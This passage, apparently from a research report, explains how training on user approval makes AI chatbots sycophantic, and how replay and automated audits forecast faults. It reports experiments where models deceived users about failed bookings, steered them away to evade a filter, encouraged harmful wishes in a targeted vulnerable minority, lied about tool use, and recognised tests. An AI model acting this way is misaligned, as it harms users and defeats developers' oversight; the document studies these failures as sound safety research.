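In all three of Cheng's experiments, people gave higher ratings to the answers that made them less willing to repair a relationship. They often described the flattering model as "objective", "fair" or "honest". The answers had changed the judgement people used to rate them. If a chatbot convinces a man that he was right to ignore his sister's calls, he will also think the chatbot assessed the quarrel accurately.

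The flattering replies also mentioned the other person and that person's point of view significantly less often. A user who has heard only one side of a quarrel may not be able to tell that the advice ignores the other.

A single rating also mixes how comforting a chatbot is with how useful it is. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots, one flattering, one neutral and one challenging, then choose one to continue with. The flattering chatbot was chosen by 54.6% of them. These people were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging chatbot more often praised its objectivity.

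Ratings also depend on when they are collected. In Kirk's trial, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones after the first conversation, but only 4 points more engaging after the twentieth. A developer that collected ratings only after first conversations would have overestimated the lasting appeal of warmth almost threefold.

Asking users whether an answer was helpful may not solve the problem. Kirk's participants found the warm and distant versions about equally helpful, but Ibrahim's participants rated conversations with the flattering chatbot as more helpful than those with the neutral one. For personal advice, a better check is to ask people with no stake in the dispute, as Cheng and colleagues did when they compared the models' answers with the forum's verdicts. These people can be wrong or share their community's prejudices, but they are not the ones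 being flattered.

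## Training experiments that produce manipulation and bias

A model trained on ratings from people who prefer flattering answers, as Cheng's participants did, will probably flatter more. Researchers have worked out when this happens, and have trained models that manipulate simulated users to win their approval. Much the same mathematics explains how an image generator can exaggerate a skew in its training data.

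### How a reward spreads an unwanted trait

In an idealised version of reinforcement learning, training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(*ηr*), where *r* is the answer's reward and *η* measures how strongly training favours higher rewards. It then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

Let *f* be any trait that a developer could score, such as flattery, with 1 for a flattering answer and 0 for any other. As *η* increases, the average of *f* changes at the rate

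d E[*f*] / d*η* = Cov(*f*, *r*) = E[*fr*] − E[*f*] E[*r*]

where E is the average over the model's answers at that stage of training. The covariance is positive if answers with the trait earn more than the others, for whatever reason. OpenAI rewarded playfulness and got goblins, because the playful answers that scored well often mentioned them.

For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, the covariance between the trait and reward is *p*(1 − *p*) times the difference in average reward between answers with and without it, where *p* is the fraction of answers that have the trait. If a model never flatters, *p* is 0, so the covariance is also 0 and flattery cannot become more common, no matter how much users would have liked it.

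Suppose that 20% of a model's answers are flattering, that *η* is 2, and that a flattering answer earns −1 while any other earns 0. Training multiplies the weight of flattering answers by *e*<sup>−2</sup>, or about 0.135, so their share falls to

(0.2 × 0.135) / (0.2 × 0.135 + 0.8) ≈ 3%

The developer then adds a second signal, based on users' clicks, which gives flattery +1.5, and averages the two equally. A flattering answer now scores (−1 + 1.5) / 2 = 0.25. Its weight grows by a factor of *e*<sup>0.5</sup>, or about 1.65, and the share of flattering answers rises to about 29%. The original signal still penalises flattery as much as before, but it now makes up only half of the total. Even if users had been indifferent to flattery, halving the penalty would have left 8% of answers flattering instead of 3%. OpenAI described a similar weakening of its primary signal in GPT-4o, but published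 no figures for comparison.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) applies this argument to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It also shows that the direction of change can reverse as training gets stronger, because exp(*ηr*) gives more and more weight to the few answers with the highest rewards. Suppose again that 20% of answers are flattering and that all the others earn 0. Of the flattering answers, 95% earn −1, but the other 5% flatter more skilfully and earn +2. Flattery earns a negative reward on average, and at *η* = 1 its share falls to 15%, so a developer who checked only at that point would conclude that training was reducing flattery. At *η* = 2 its share is 42%, and nearly all of it is the skilful kind.

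### How raters' preferences become a reward

Developers often obtain the reward by asking people which of two answers is better, then training a reward model whose scores predict their choices. In the widely used Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is

1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(*r*₁ − *r*₂)</sup>)

If people choose, in 60% of comparisons, an answer that agrees with the user over one that corrects the user, the agreeing answer's reward is higher by ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. With *η* = 2, this mild preference would raise the share of agreeing answers from 20% to 36%.

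Raters may favour agreement because it seems supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that this bias is stronger when the person who asked the question also rates the answers. Someone who believes a myth is more likely than an independent rater to mark down an answer that corrects it. Users who click thumbs-up are rating answers to their own questions, so if the conjecture is right, their clicks are a riskier training signal than independent raters' judgements.

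The researchers tested how often publicly available reward models favour answers that agree with a user's error. They took factual questions and added a mistaken suggestion from the user, or had the user challenge the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with the reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the answers that agreed scored higher on average.

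Next, the researchers optimised harder for reward by having a model write *N* answers to each prompt and keeping the one with the highest score. As *N* grew, the chosen answers became more sycophantic on prompts where the reward model scored agreement higher, and less sycophantic on the others. This supports the theory well, because the researchers had measured the reward gap on answers from a different model. It also shows that human feedback doesn't always increase sycophancy, since a larger *N* made the answers more truthful on most of these prompts.

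Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a user's false belief. In the example with two averaged signals, a penalty of 0.25 would keep flattery at 20%. They prove that, for a given *η*, their penalty prevents any increase in sycophancy while changing the trained model as little as possible, but they did not train a model with it. The penalty does not reduce the sycophancy a model already had, and it needs software that can recognise agreement. Agreement is difficult to recognise when a user only implies a belief, or when an answer endorses it by leaving out the evidence against it. Training could also favour forms of agreement that the software fails to detect.

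### Models trained on simulated thumbs

Five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied an extreme case of training on users' approval in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already received safety training. In each round, it held new conversations with simulated users, and another language model, playing the user, rated its answers from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the model on both, and repeated the process. They did this in four settings.

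| Setting | What users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as to gamble or steal | To encourage the wish, sometimes with advice on carrying it out |
| Booking help | Not hearing that the booking tool had failed | To claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of it |
| Advice on trying something harmful | The good experience they had after doing it | To leave out the risks, so that more users went ahead |
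| Political questions | Agreement with their views | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. The original model had behaved almost entirely properly, apart from some of its advice on harmful acts and a good deal of political agreement. Google's Gemma 2 models, including the largest (27 billion parameters), also became much more harmful under the same training.

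Not every user in a therapy conversation wants encouragement to relapse, so the researchers made most users reward sound advice and only a minority reward harmful support. The model saw notes on each user's character, which described those in the minority as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage their harmful wishes while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This behaviour earns the most reward because it pleases both groups.

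The model could distinguish users even when the notes didn't mention gullibility. In one variant, the only sign of which users rewarded harm was that the notes associated that half with the colour red and the other half with blue. The model learned this distinction faster than it had with the notes about gullibility. In another variant, the opening messages were identical, so the model could tell users apart only by how the conversation developed. It made many more mistakes, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with users who rewarded harm and 20% of those with users who did not.

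So few users may have such an effect partly because training uses only the best- and worst-rated conversations. If it treats the best-rated sixteenth of all conversations as thumbs-up examples, a very satisfied 2% of users could supply nearly a third of them. Something similar could happen in a real product if its most enthusiastic users click much more often than the rest.

Standard tests detected little of the harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues ran two tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language on the trained models, and the scores often stayed about the same. They did not change at all for the model that targeted 2% of users. One of the sycophancy tests asks quiz questions and adds a user's guess at the answer. These prompts contain no information about the user's character, so they give the model no cue to behave differently. However, the harmful behaviour did extend beyond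 the training prompts. A model trained to give risky advice also lied about bookings.

### Remedies that partly backfired

The researchers mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, but this did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations, even when the examples made up as much as three-quarters of the data. The examples did improve the model's scores on the standard tests, which would have falsely reassured a developer who relied on those scores.

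Another remedy was to use GPT-4o-mini to filter out conversations it judged harmful before the model trained on them. This often reduced the harm, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from falsely claiming that a booking had succeeded, but the model instead learned to steer users away from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. The filter often missed this, although the researchers had told it that users could not see the tool's errors and that hiding them was deceptive. Users are also less likely to discover the steering than a false confirmation, because those who decide not to travel may never find out that the tool had failed.

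Williams and colleagues also asked one of the therapy models to write out its reasoning before it answered. The model almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. In one example, it told a man recovering from methamphetamine addiction to take a small dose to keep his job, after reasoning that this would help him feel worthy and hopeful. These examples can't establish that the model planned to manipulate users, because an elaborate prompt repeatedly asked for the motives behind the answer, and written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its answer. They do suggest that developers can't rely on such reasoning to reveal harm, since it may consist of excuses.

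### How realistic were the simulated users?

The researchers acknowledge that parts of their set-up were artificial. The booking tool failed every time, and simulated users who tried something harmful tended to enjoy it and then rate the chatbot more highly. In the therapy conversations, the researchers' instructions determined which simulated users would reward harmful support. The experiment shows what a model can learn from such feedback, but not how often real people would give it.

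Williams and colleagues reply that only a small minority of users needs to give such feedback. The booking setting depends even less on unusual users, because ordinary users can't see a failed tool call and any of them might approve of a false confirmation. Claude's users also gave high ratings to some conversations that seemed to mislead them, which supports part of this premise. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), a paper on models that compete for audiences, cites research in which language models reproduced aspects of human thinking. That research makes simulated users more credible in general, but it is little evidence of how a person with an addiction would rate bad advice.

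A bigger difference from real products is that the simulations rewarded models almost entirely for user approval. Developers normally combine several signals and have far fewer feedback clicks than conversations. GPT-4o's sycophancy was much milder than the behaviour of Williams's models, and OpenAI did not report that the model targeted particular users. The simulations are better evidence for the kind of fault to expect than for its severity.

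Later studies each support part of the result. Shapira and colleagues confirmed that optimising a model for reward increases sycophancy when the reward favours it, but they did not test whether the model targeted particular users. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) reports that a small amount of malicious feedback from a few ordinary users can spread false information into the answers everyone else sees. In the therapy experiment, a few users' feedback changed only how the model treated people like them.

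Evidence from real people comes mainly from paid raters. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues, also from 2024, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead the people checking their answers to factual and coding questions. The model usually has no information about a paid rater, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. A chatbot with memory may have stored details about a user's job, illnesses and worries that it could use to target them individually. Repeating the therapy experiment with real users would be expensive and probably unethical.

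### Training for warmth

A model can become more sycophantic even without any reward for approval. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained five models (Llama 8B, Llama 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen 32B and GPT-4o) to sound friendlier, then checked the factual accuracy of their answers.

In the preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), the training examples came from 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT, containing 3,667 answers. GPT-4o rewrote each answer in a warmer style, following instructions to use empathy, reassurance, informal language and an inclusive "we" while preserving the answer's meaning and factual accuracy. The five models then learned to imitate the rewritten answers.

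The researchers tested each model before and after this training with 1,625 questions on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models got 4% to 35% of the answers wrong, depending on the task. The warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher on average. It rose most on medical questions, by 8.6 points, and least on general knowledge, by 4.9. The paper's abstract gives an increase of 10 to 30 points, which is above the average for every task, so it must describe particular models or conditions.

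The gap widened when the researchers added personal remarks or mistaken beliefs to the questions.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| A remark expressing admiration or deference | 5.2 |
| A remark expressing any emotion | 8.9 |
| A remark expressing sadness | 11.9 |
| A mistaken belief about the answer | 11.0 |
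| A mistaken belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

In the paper's example, a user says they feel down about everything and think the Earth is flat. The original model replies that the Earth is a sphere, while the warm one replies with sympathy and tells the user they are right.

### Was it really the warmth?

Any further training can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran several controls. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, and they refused harmful requests about as often. Llama 8B, however, lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test, so some of its extra errors may reflect general damage. The warm models also wrote shorter answers, but adjusting for length reduced the average increase in errors only slightly, to 7.0 points.

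The most informative control used the same conversations with the answers rewritten in a cold style, direct and emotionally neutral. The researchers trained three of the five models on these. The change in error rate ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, and the cold models consistently made fewer errors than the warm ones. Training on those conversations was therefore not enough to cause the warm models' extra errors. Using a system prompt to tell the original models to be warm also increased errors, but by a smaller amount and less consistently.

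The controls don't show which part of warmth is responsible. The rewriting instructions for GPT-4o also included acknowledging and validating users' feelings. A model may learn from this to validate their claims as well, in which case jokes and informal language could be harmless. The comparison with cold answers can't separate these possibilities, because those answers differed from the warm ones in directness and other ways. It would help to train one set of models on friendly answers that validate feelings and another on equally friendly answers that don't.

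Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warmth and honesty often conflict in human conversation because people soften bad news and tell white lies to spare each other's feelings. A model that has learned from such conversations may treat warm language and agreement as one style, so training it to be warmer also makes it agree more. This resembles the covariance argument, except that the link is in human writing rather than in a reward. If this explanation is correct, training on examples of people who disagree kindly, such as skilled therapists, might weaken the link, but the researchers did not try this. Their results show that a developer who trains for warmth alone, without checking accuracy on personal messages, may lose accuracy without noticing, but they don't show that a warm model has to be less accurate.

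### How guidance exaggerates a skew

Many image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps until a picture appears. At each step the model makes one prediction that uses the prompt and another that ignores it. Guidance pushes the picture further in the direction that the prompt suggests:

guided prediction = prediction without prompt + *w* × (prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt)

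At a strength of *w* = 1, this is the prediction with the prompt. Higher values make pictures match the prompt more closely but reduce their variety. Users of some generators can set *w*.

In the ideal case, guidance produces a picture *x* for a prompt *y* with a probability proportional to *p*(*x*) *p*(*y*|*x*)<sup>*w*</sup>. Here *p*(*x*) is how likely the picture is without a prompt, and *p*(*y*|*x*) is how well the prompt fits the picture. This is the same reweighting as in reinforcement learning, with ln *p*(*y*|*x*) as the reward and *w* in place of *η*. If the model assigns a higher *p*(*y*|*x*) to the word "lawyer" for pictures of men, stronger guidance produces more men.

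Suppose that half of the people the model draws without a prompt are men, and that the prompt fits pictures of men and women in the ratio 7 to 3. At *w* = 1, 70% of the lawyers are men. At *w* = 3 the share is

7³ / (7³ + 3³) = 343 / 370 ≈ 93%

At *w* = 5 it is nearly 99%. The user has asked only for a closer match to "lawyer", but the model's representation of a lawyer includes being male, so a closer match also means more men.

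The calculation assumes that the prompt fits every picture of a man equally well, and likewise every picture of a woman. But the fit varies within each group, and at high guidance strengths the best-fitting pictures dominate. Real samplers also apply guidance to noisy, unfinished pictures in a limited number of steps, so the finished pictures don't exactly follow the distribution that the formula describes.

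### Amplification in experiments

*How I Met Your Bias* trained small diffusion models on datasets with a known bias to get a reliable baseline. One dataset contained handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, with each digit usually on its own colour. Another contained faces, where nearly all the young people were women and nearly all the old people were men. Stronger guidance made the generated images more biased. They were more skewed than the training data when guidance was strong, and less skewed than the training data when guidance was weak and there were few steps.

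The number of sampling steps also affected the bias on its own. When the researchers asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for portraits of a lawyer, the share of men rose from 95% to 99% as they increased the number of steps. With few steps, the sampler makes numerical errors early on, and the researchers suspect that these push some pictures towards less typical results. Picture quality stopped improving well before the bias stopped rising, so a developer could reduce the bias slightly by using fewer steps, though even the lowest setting produced 95% men.

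It remains difficult to establish a baseline for measuring bias in large generators trained on web pictures. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) compared pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 with the pictures used to train them. At first the model seemed to exaggerate gender stereotypes considerably. Much of the difference disappeared once the researchers allowed for the mismatch between training captions and test prompts, but some remained.

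Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, avoid needing that baseline by comparing a model with itself at different strengths. They divide the total bias into two parts:

total bias = (share at *w* − share at a reference strength) + (share at the reference strength − target share)

One part of the bias comes from guidance and the other from the model. When FLUX.2, a recent open model, generated pictures of 33 occupations at five guidance strengths, the gap between the highest and lowest share of women for each occupation averaged 15.9 percentage points. An audit at a single strength can therefore miss much of the bias that users encounter.

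Guidance also favoured men more than women. For occupations in which most US workers are men, stronger guidance on FLUX.2 increased the share of men in 96% of cases, by an average of 18 points when it did. For occupations in which most are women, it increased the share of women in only 40% of cases. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the pictures the models produce without a prompt, which appear to be mostly of women. On FLUX.2, stronger guidance tended to reduce women's share of the pictures if that share was below a turning point of about 63% at low guidance.

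Suppose 62% of the people in unprompted pictures are women, and a prompt for some occupation gives 55% women at *w* = 1. Because the prompt lowers the share of women, guidance under the ideal formula lowers it further, to about 41% at *w* = 3. Most people pictured in that occupation are then men, even though women are the majority both without a prompt and at *w* = 1.

This suggests a remedy, which is to change the prediction that ignores the prompt. Kim and colleagues shifted it towards men or women by an amount chosen for each occupation. On FLUX.2, this cut the average range from 15.9 points to 8.4 without noticeably reducing picture quality. The shift did little to reduce the bias in the model itself. At the worst strength for each occupation, women's share was still 36 points from half on average, down from 44.

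The reverse problem affects models that developers have already corrected. Kim and colleagues varied the guidance strength in two versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that earlier methods had made fairer at a strength of 7.5. Women's share varied by 13 points on average in one version and 19 in the other. Correcting the guidance kept the shares more stable than retraining with several strengths or separately for each one. To verify a correction, an auditor therefore has to repeat the test at each strength that users can choose. This takes a lot of computation, because every combination of prompt, strength and random starting noise needs a complete run of the generator. *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) proposes a method that needs fewer runs. It learns from a sample of runs how the shares change and estimates the rest.

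## Why tests before release miss these harms, and how far they can be forecast

Testers can try only a small sample of what users will ask. Whether they find a fault depends on how common it is, whom it affects, how closely their prompts resemble real use, and how long they test.

### Rare behaviour

Suppose that a share *p* of a model's replies in ordinary use show some fault. If testers draw *n* prompts at random from ordinary use, the chance that they see no example of it is

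(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

In calculator hacking, a model uses its browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched the web. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI found this fault in 35.2 of every 100,000 replies by GPT-5.4. At that rate, a test with 1,000 prompts has a 70% chance of missing it, and testers need about 8,500 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A chatbot that writes 100 million replies a day would produce about 35,000 examples.

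A clean result from a small test is therefore weak evidence. If a fault appears in none of 1,000 replies, testers can be 95% confident only that its rate is below about 0.3%. That would still allow up to about 300,000 cases a day on the same chatbot.

Finding out whether a new model is worse than the old one takes even more data. GPT-5.4 reinforced delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs in 5.2 of every 100,000 replies. A sample of 100,000 replies would contain about five cases on average, but could easily contain three or eight by chance. Testers need roughly 100 cases, or 1.9 million replies, to measure the rate to within about 10%.

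Testers can learn more from each prompt by running it many times. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used the probability *p<sub>i</sub>* that prompt *i* produces a harmful answer, which may be above zero even if the first answer is harmless. Across *n* prompts, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p<sub>n</sub>*)

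Much of this risk usually comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities, and a larger sample will contain prompts with even higher ones. To predict how high, the researchers gave each prompt a score of −ln(−ln *p<sub>i</sub>*). Among the riskiest prompts, the logarithm of the share that exceed a given score falls in a nearly straight line as the score rises. They fitted this line to the ten highest scores and extended it.

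Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk across 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. That is a wide margin, but a tester who only counted harmful answers to the 900 prompts might have found none. The method requires test prompts that resemble the real ones, and its forecasts can change with the prompts sampled. The researchers tried it on behaviour such as giving instructions for dangerous chemicals, so its accuracy for flattery or bias has not yet been shown.

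### Harms to a minority of users

An A/B test can include enough real users to reveal rare behaviour, but developers usually judge the results by averages. Suppose a new model harms 2% of users by telling them what they want to hear, and their approval rises from 50% to 90% as a result. If everyone else's approval stays at 80%, average approval rises from 79.4% to 80.2%, so the new model appears better in the test.

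A larger test would make this mistake more likely. With about 39,000 users per group, each giving one rating, the developer would have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant improvement.

Averages can also hide harm that users do notice. If approval among 2% of users fell from 80% to 20%, the overall average would drop by only 1.2 points, and a rise of 1.3 points among the other 98% would more than offset it. The developer could check groups of users separately, but only if it knew which users to group together. Training can concentrate harm in a small group, as it did with the model that learned to encourage harmful wishes in 2% of simulated users while treating the rest well.

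Averages hide bias in a similar way. If an image generator draws women in 90% of its pictures of nurses and 10% of its pictures of pilots, the average across the two jobs is 50%, which looks balanced.

### Unusual prompts, short conversations and slow harms

Developers often test models with prompts that are harder than ordinary ones. OpenAI, for example, keeps sets of difficult prompts from conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. These sets are useful for stress tests, but a model can improve on them while getting worse in ordinary use, or the reverse. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the failure rate on difficult prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the rate in real use fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies. GPT-5.4 failed on almost none of the difficult prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, but it still helped with such wrongdoing in 11.4 of every 100,000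 real replies.

Tests of single replies also understate the risk to people who have long conversations with a chatbot. If each reply has an independent 0.5% chance of containing harmful advice, 39% of users who receive 100 replies will get some. The risk per reply may also rise as a conversation gets longer, as it did when Moore and colleagues added hundreds of earlier messages to conversations about suicide.

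Dependence on a chatbot may take weeks to develop, and some models are replaced sooner than that. OpenAI's sample of conversations with GPT-5.1 runs from 12 November to 9 December 2025, and its sample for GPT-5.2 begins on 11 December. If those dates roughly match the releases, a four-week trial of GPT-5.1 that started on its release day would have ended just as GPT-5.2 came out. Running the trial before release would have delayed GPT-5.1 by about as long as it was the latest model.

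### Models that recognise tests

Some models can distinguish tests from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work as real use or evaluation. It labelled at least 98.9% of the records from each group of traditional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of those from real use.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not check for one while working on a task. Statements that the model was being tested for good conduct appeared in GPT-5.2's written reasoning in 0.018% of real conversations and in 1.2% to 26.8% of traditional conduct tests, depending on the type of test. In the tests, these statements were also more likely to appear to influence the model's behaviour. If a model behaves better when it identifies a conversation as a possible test, the results will underestimate how often it misbehaves with users.

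### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's deployment simulation is meant to address several of these problems by replacing invented prompts with real conversations. It has five steps:

1. Staff draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and remove the rest.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
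3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Staff add any important new kinds to the list, fix a method for detecting each, and measure how often each occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After release, staff apply the same methods to real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four releases from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They used only the Thinking versions, which reason before answering, and left out business accounts, users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. GPT-5 graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned forbidden or sensitive content, such as hate, reinforcing delusions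 and encouraging emotional reliance. The other nine included inventing facts and lying about tool use.

The replayed conversations looked much less like tests. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of them as evaluations, almost the same as the figure for real use.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The researchers first compared how well replay and the difficult prompts predicted whether a fault would become more or less common, across three changes of model. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 (92%) and the difficult prompts in seven (54%).

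This advantage depends heavily on one subject, extremism, which accounts for three of the five cases where replay was right and the difficult prompts were wrong. No model failed any of the difficult prompts on extremism, so those prompts predicted no change, which the researchers counted as wrong. Replay was right in nine of the ten remaining cases, and the difficult prompts in seven. Across all 27 cases, including those with small changes, replay was right in 20 and the difficult prompts in 16.

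The forecasts of exact rates for GPT-5.4 varied more in quality. The table gives some of these forecasts per 100,000 replies, alongside the rate for the previous model, GPT-5.2.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
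| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Inventing facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay predicted the threefold rise in lying about tools almost exactly. It would also have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to do it, but it underestimated the rate of calculator hacking in GPT-5.4 by a factor of 21. It forecast little change in emotional reliance, the category closest to manipulation, which in fact rose substantially, to about three times the forecast rate.

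Assuming that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one takes much less work than replay. For GPT-5.4, replay was more accurate than this assumption in 11 of the 20 categories, but on average it was no better (*p* = 0.66). Williams, Sheahan and colleagues explain that many rates hardly changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which favours the assumption. Replay was closer in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This is useful because large changes matter most for a launch decision, but developers don't know in advance which rates will change.

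The forecasts in the table also date from after GPT-5.4's release. OpenAI registered its first set on 6 March 2026, then improved the simulation and registered a new set on 20 April. No one on the team had looked at the results by then, so they could not have fitted the new forecasts to them. The March forecasts, which preceded the release, also failed to beat the assumption of no change (*p* = 0.64).

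To trace the errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer messages from the period when it was in real use. Since the messages came from the right period, any remaining error had to come mainly from the simulation. Most of the largest errors came from this source, and with a perfect simulation the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the simulation was off mainly because it generated replies with different software from the real product's, a problem they say they have since addressed.

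Better software will not remove the uncertainty about what users will ask. In the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. Changes to the system prompt may have caused some of that variation, but the researchers concluded that developers should probably replay only the most recent conversations.

The evidence that replay can find unlisted faults is weaker. OpenAI knew of only one important new fault in these releases, calculator hacking, so the automated search has been shown to find just one such fault, and it was fairly common. OpenAI also does not expect replay, at the scale of these experiments, to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

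### Which faults a replay could catch

The flattery in GPT-4o's April 2025 update was frequent and visible in single replies, so a replay could probably have caught it. But OpenAI would have needed a way to grade it, and even the 2026 list had no category for plain flattery.

Replays would work just as well for companion apps' responses to goodbyes. A developer could replay conversations up to the farewell and count the replies that press the user to stay. To catch mentions of goblins, it would only have to count words. A replay could have revealed Grok's extremist posts only if it had included the old instructions that caused them. Those instructions arrived in a code update, not with a new model, so xAI would have had to run a replay for every such update.

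Replays can also reveal some dangers of long conversations, because the replayed part can be long even though the new model adds only one reply. If a user has spent hours describing a conspiracy, testers can see whether the new model questions it. They can't see whether the new model would have led the user to that belief, because the old model wrote all the earlier replies. A model that slowly makes people more dependent could therefore do well in a replay. OpenAI wrote that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve its estimates in early experiments, but those estimates were average rates across all users, so a few users whose conversations gradually got worse would barely affect them.

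A grader who reads one reply at a time will mostly miss bias between groups. Developers could look for it by taking a real request, changing only the name or dialect, and comparing the new model's answers to both versions. Using real requests matters because realistic details can greatly affect the result, as Karvonen and Marks found.

### Public conversations

Outside researchers usually can't use a company's private conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues therefore repeated the replay with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose contributors got free access to ChatGPT and agreed to the release of their chats. Predictions from the WildChat replay were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. In 63.9% of comparisons between two models, the WildChat replay correctly predicted which would misbehave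 more often, compared with 50% for guessing.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, report that WildChat conversations led GPT-5.1 to use its browser as a calculator about as often as real use did, even though the conversations predate the fault. WildChat is much less suitable for studying slow manipulation, because about two-thirds of the sampled conversations contain no more than two user messages, and 3% are just a greeting. People who know that their chats will become public may also be less likely to confide in a chatbot.

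### Automated audits over many turns

A replay stops after one reply, but an automated audit can continue the conversation. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes a tool of that name in which one language model, the auditor, plays the user and invents any files or tools the scenario needs. The model under test responds over many turns, and a third model, the judge, scores the conversation. The auditor can return to an earlier point and try another approach. Researchers only need to write a plain-language description of a scenario, such as a hospital patient who believes their doctor is poisoning them through a drip.

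Anthropic used Petri to test 14 models in 111 scenarios. Its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 encouraged users' delusions far less often than other models did. Five models from three companies served as auditors and judges, which limits the influence of any one model. Anthropic still found slight evidence that some judges favoured models from their own developer.

In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) used Petri to test how chatbots respond to vulnerable users. They created 30 characters by combining five conditions, such as psychosis and depression, with six aims, such as seeking approval for a risky act. They ran each character three times with each of nine chatbots, producing 810 conversations of up to ten turns. A judge model scored how concerning each reply was, from 1 to 10.

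Scores were highest for simulated users with psychosis or mania, and they rose as conversations went on, so a test of only the first replies would have missed much of this. Some of the increase may have come from the simulated users, who were told to provoke a failure and could press harder over time. But the chatbots behaved better with simulated users who had the same aims and no mental illness, so pressure alone does not explain the scores.

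Twenty-seven clinicians also rated a sample of the replies. Their ratings correlated at 0.49 with the judge model's and at 0.41 with one another's. The judge model was therefore about as reliable as another clinician, but clinicians often disagreed about what was concerning.

Automated audits also allow tests that would be unethical with people. In their study of manipulation, Akbulut and colleagues had a language model play people with different levels of expertise and resistance to persuasion. Because no real person read the replies, the researchers could instruct the tested model to be more aggressive than in their human experiments.

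The main disadvantage of an audit is that it can't estimate how often a fault will occur in real use. A scenario may be very rare in practice, and the auditor may push much harder than a real user would. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), which expanded the collection to 181 scenarios, states that scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because the mix of scenarios is largely arbitrary. Researchers also have to think of a scenario before they can test it, so an audit is less likely than a replay to reveal a fault in everyday requests.

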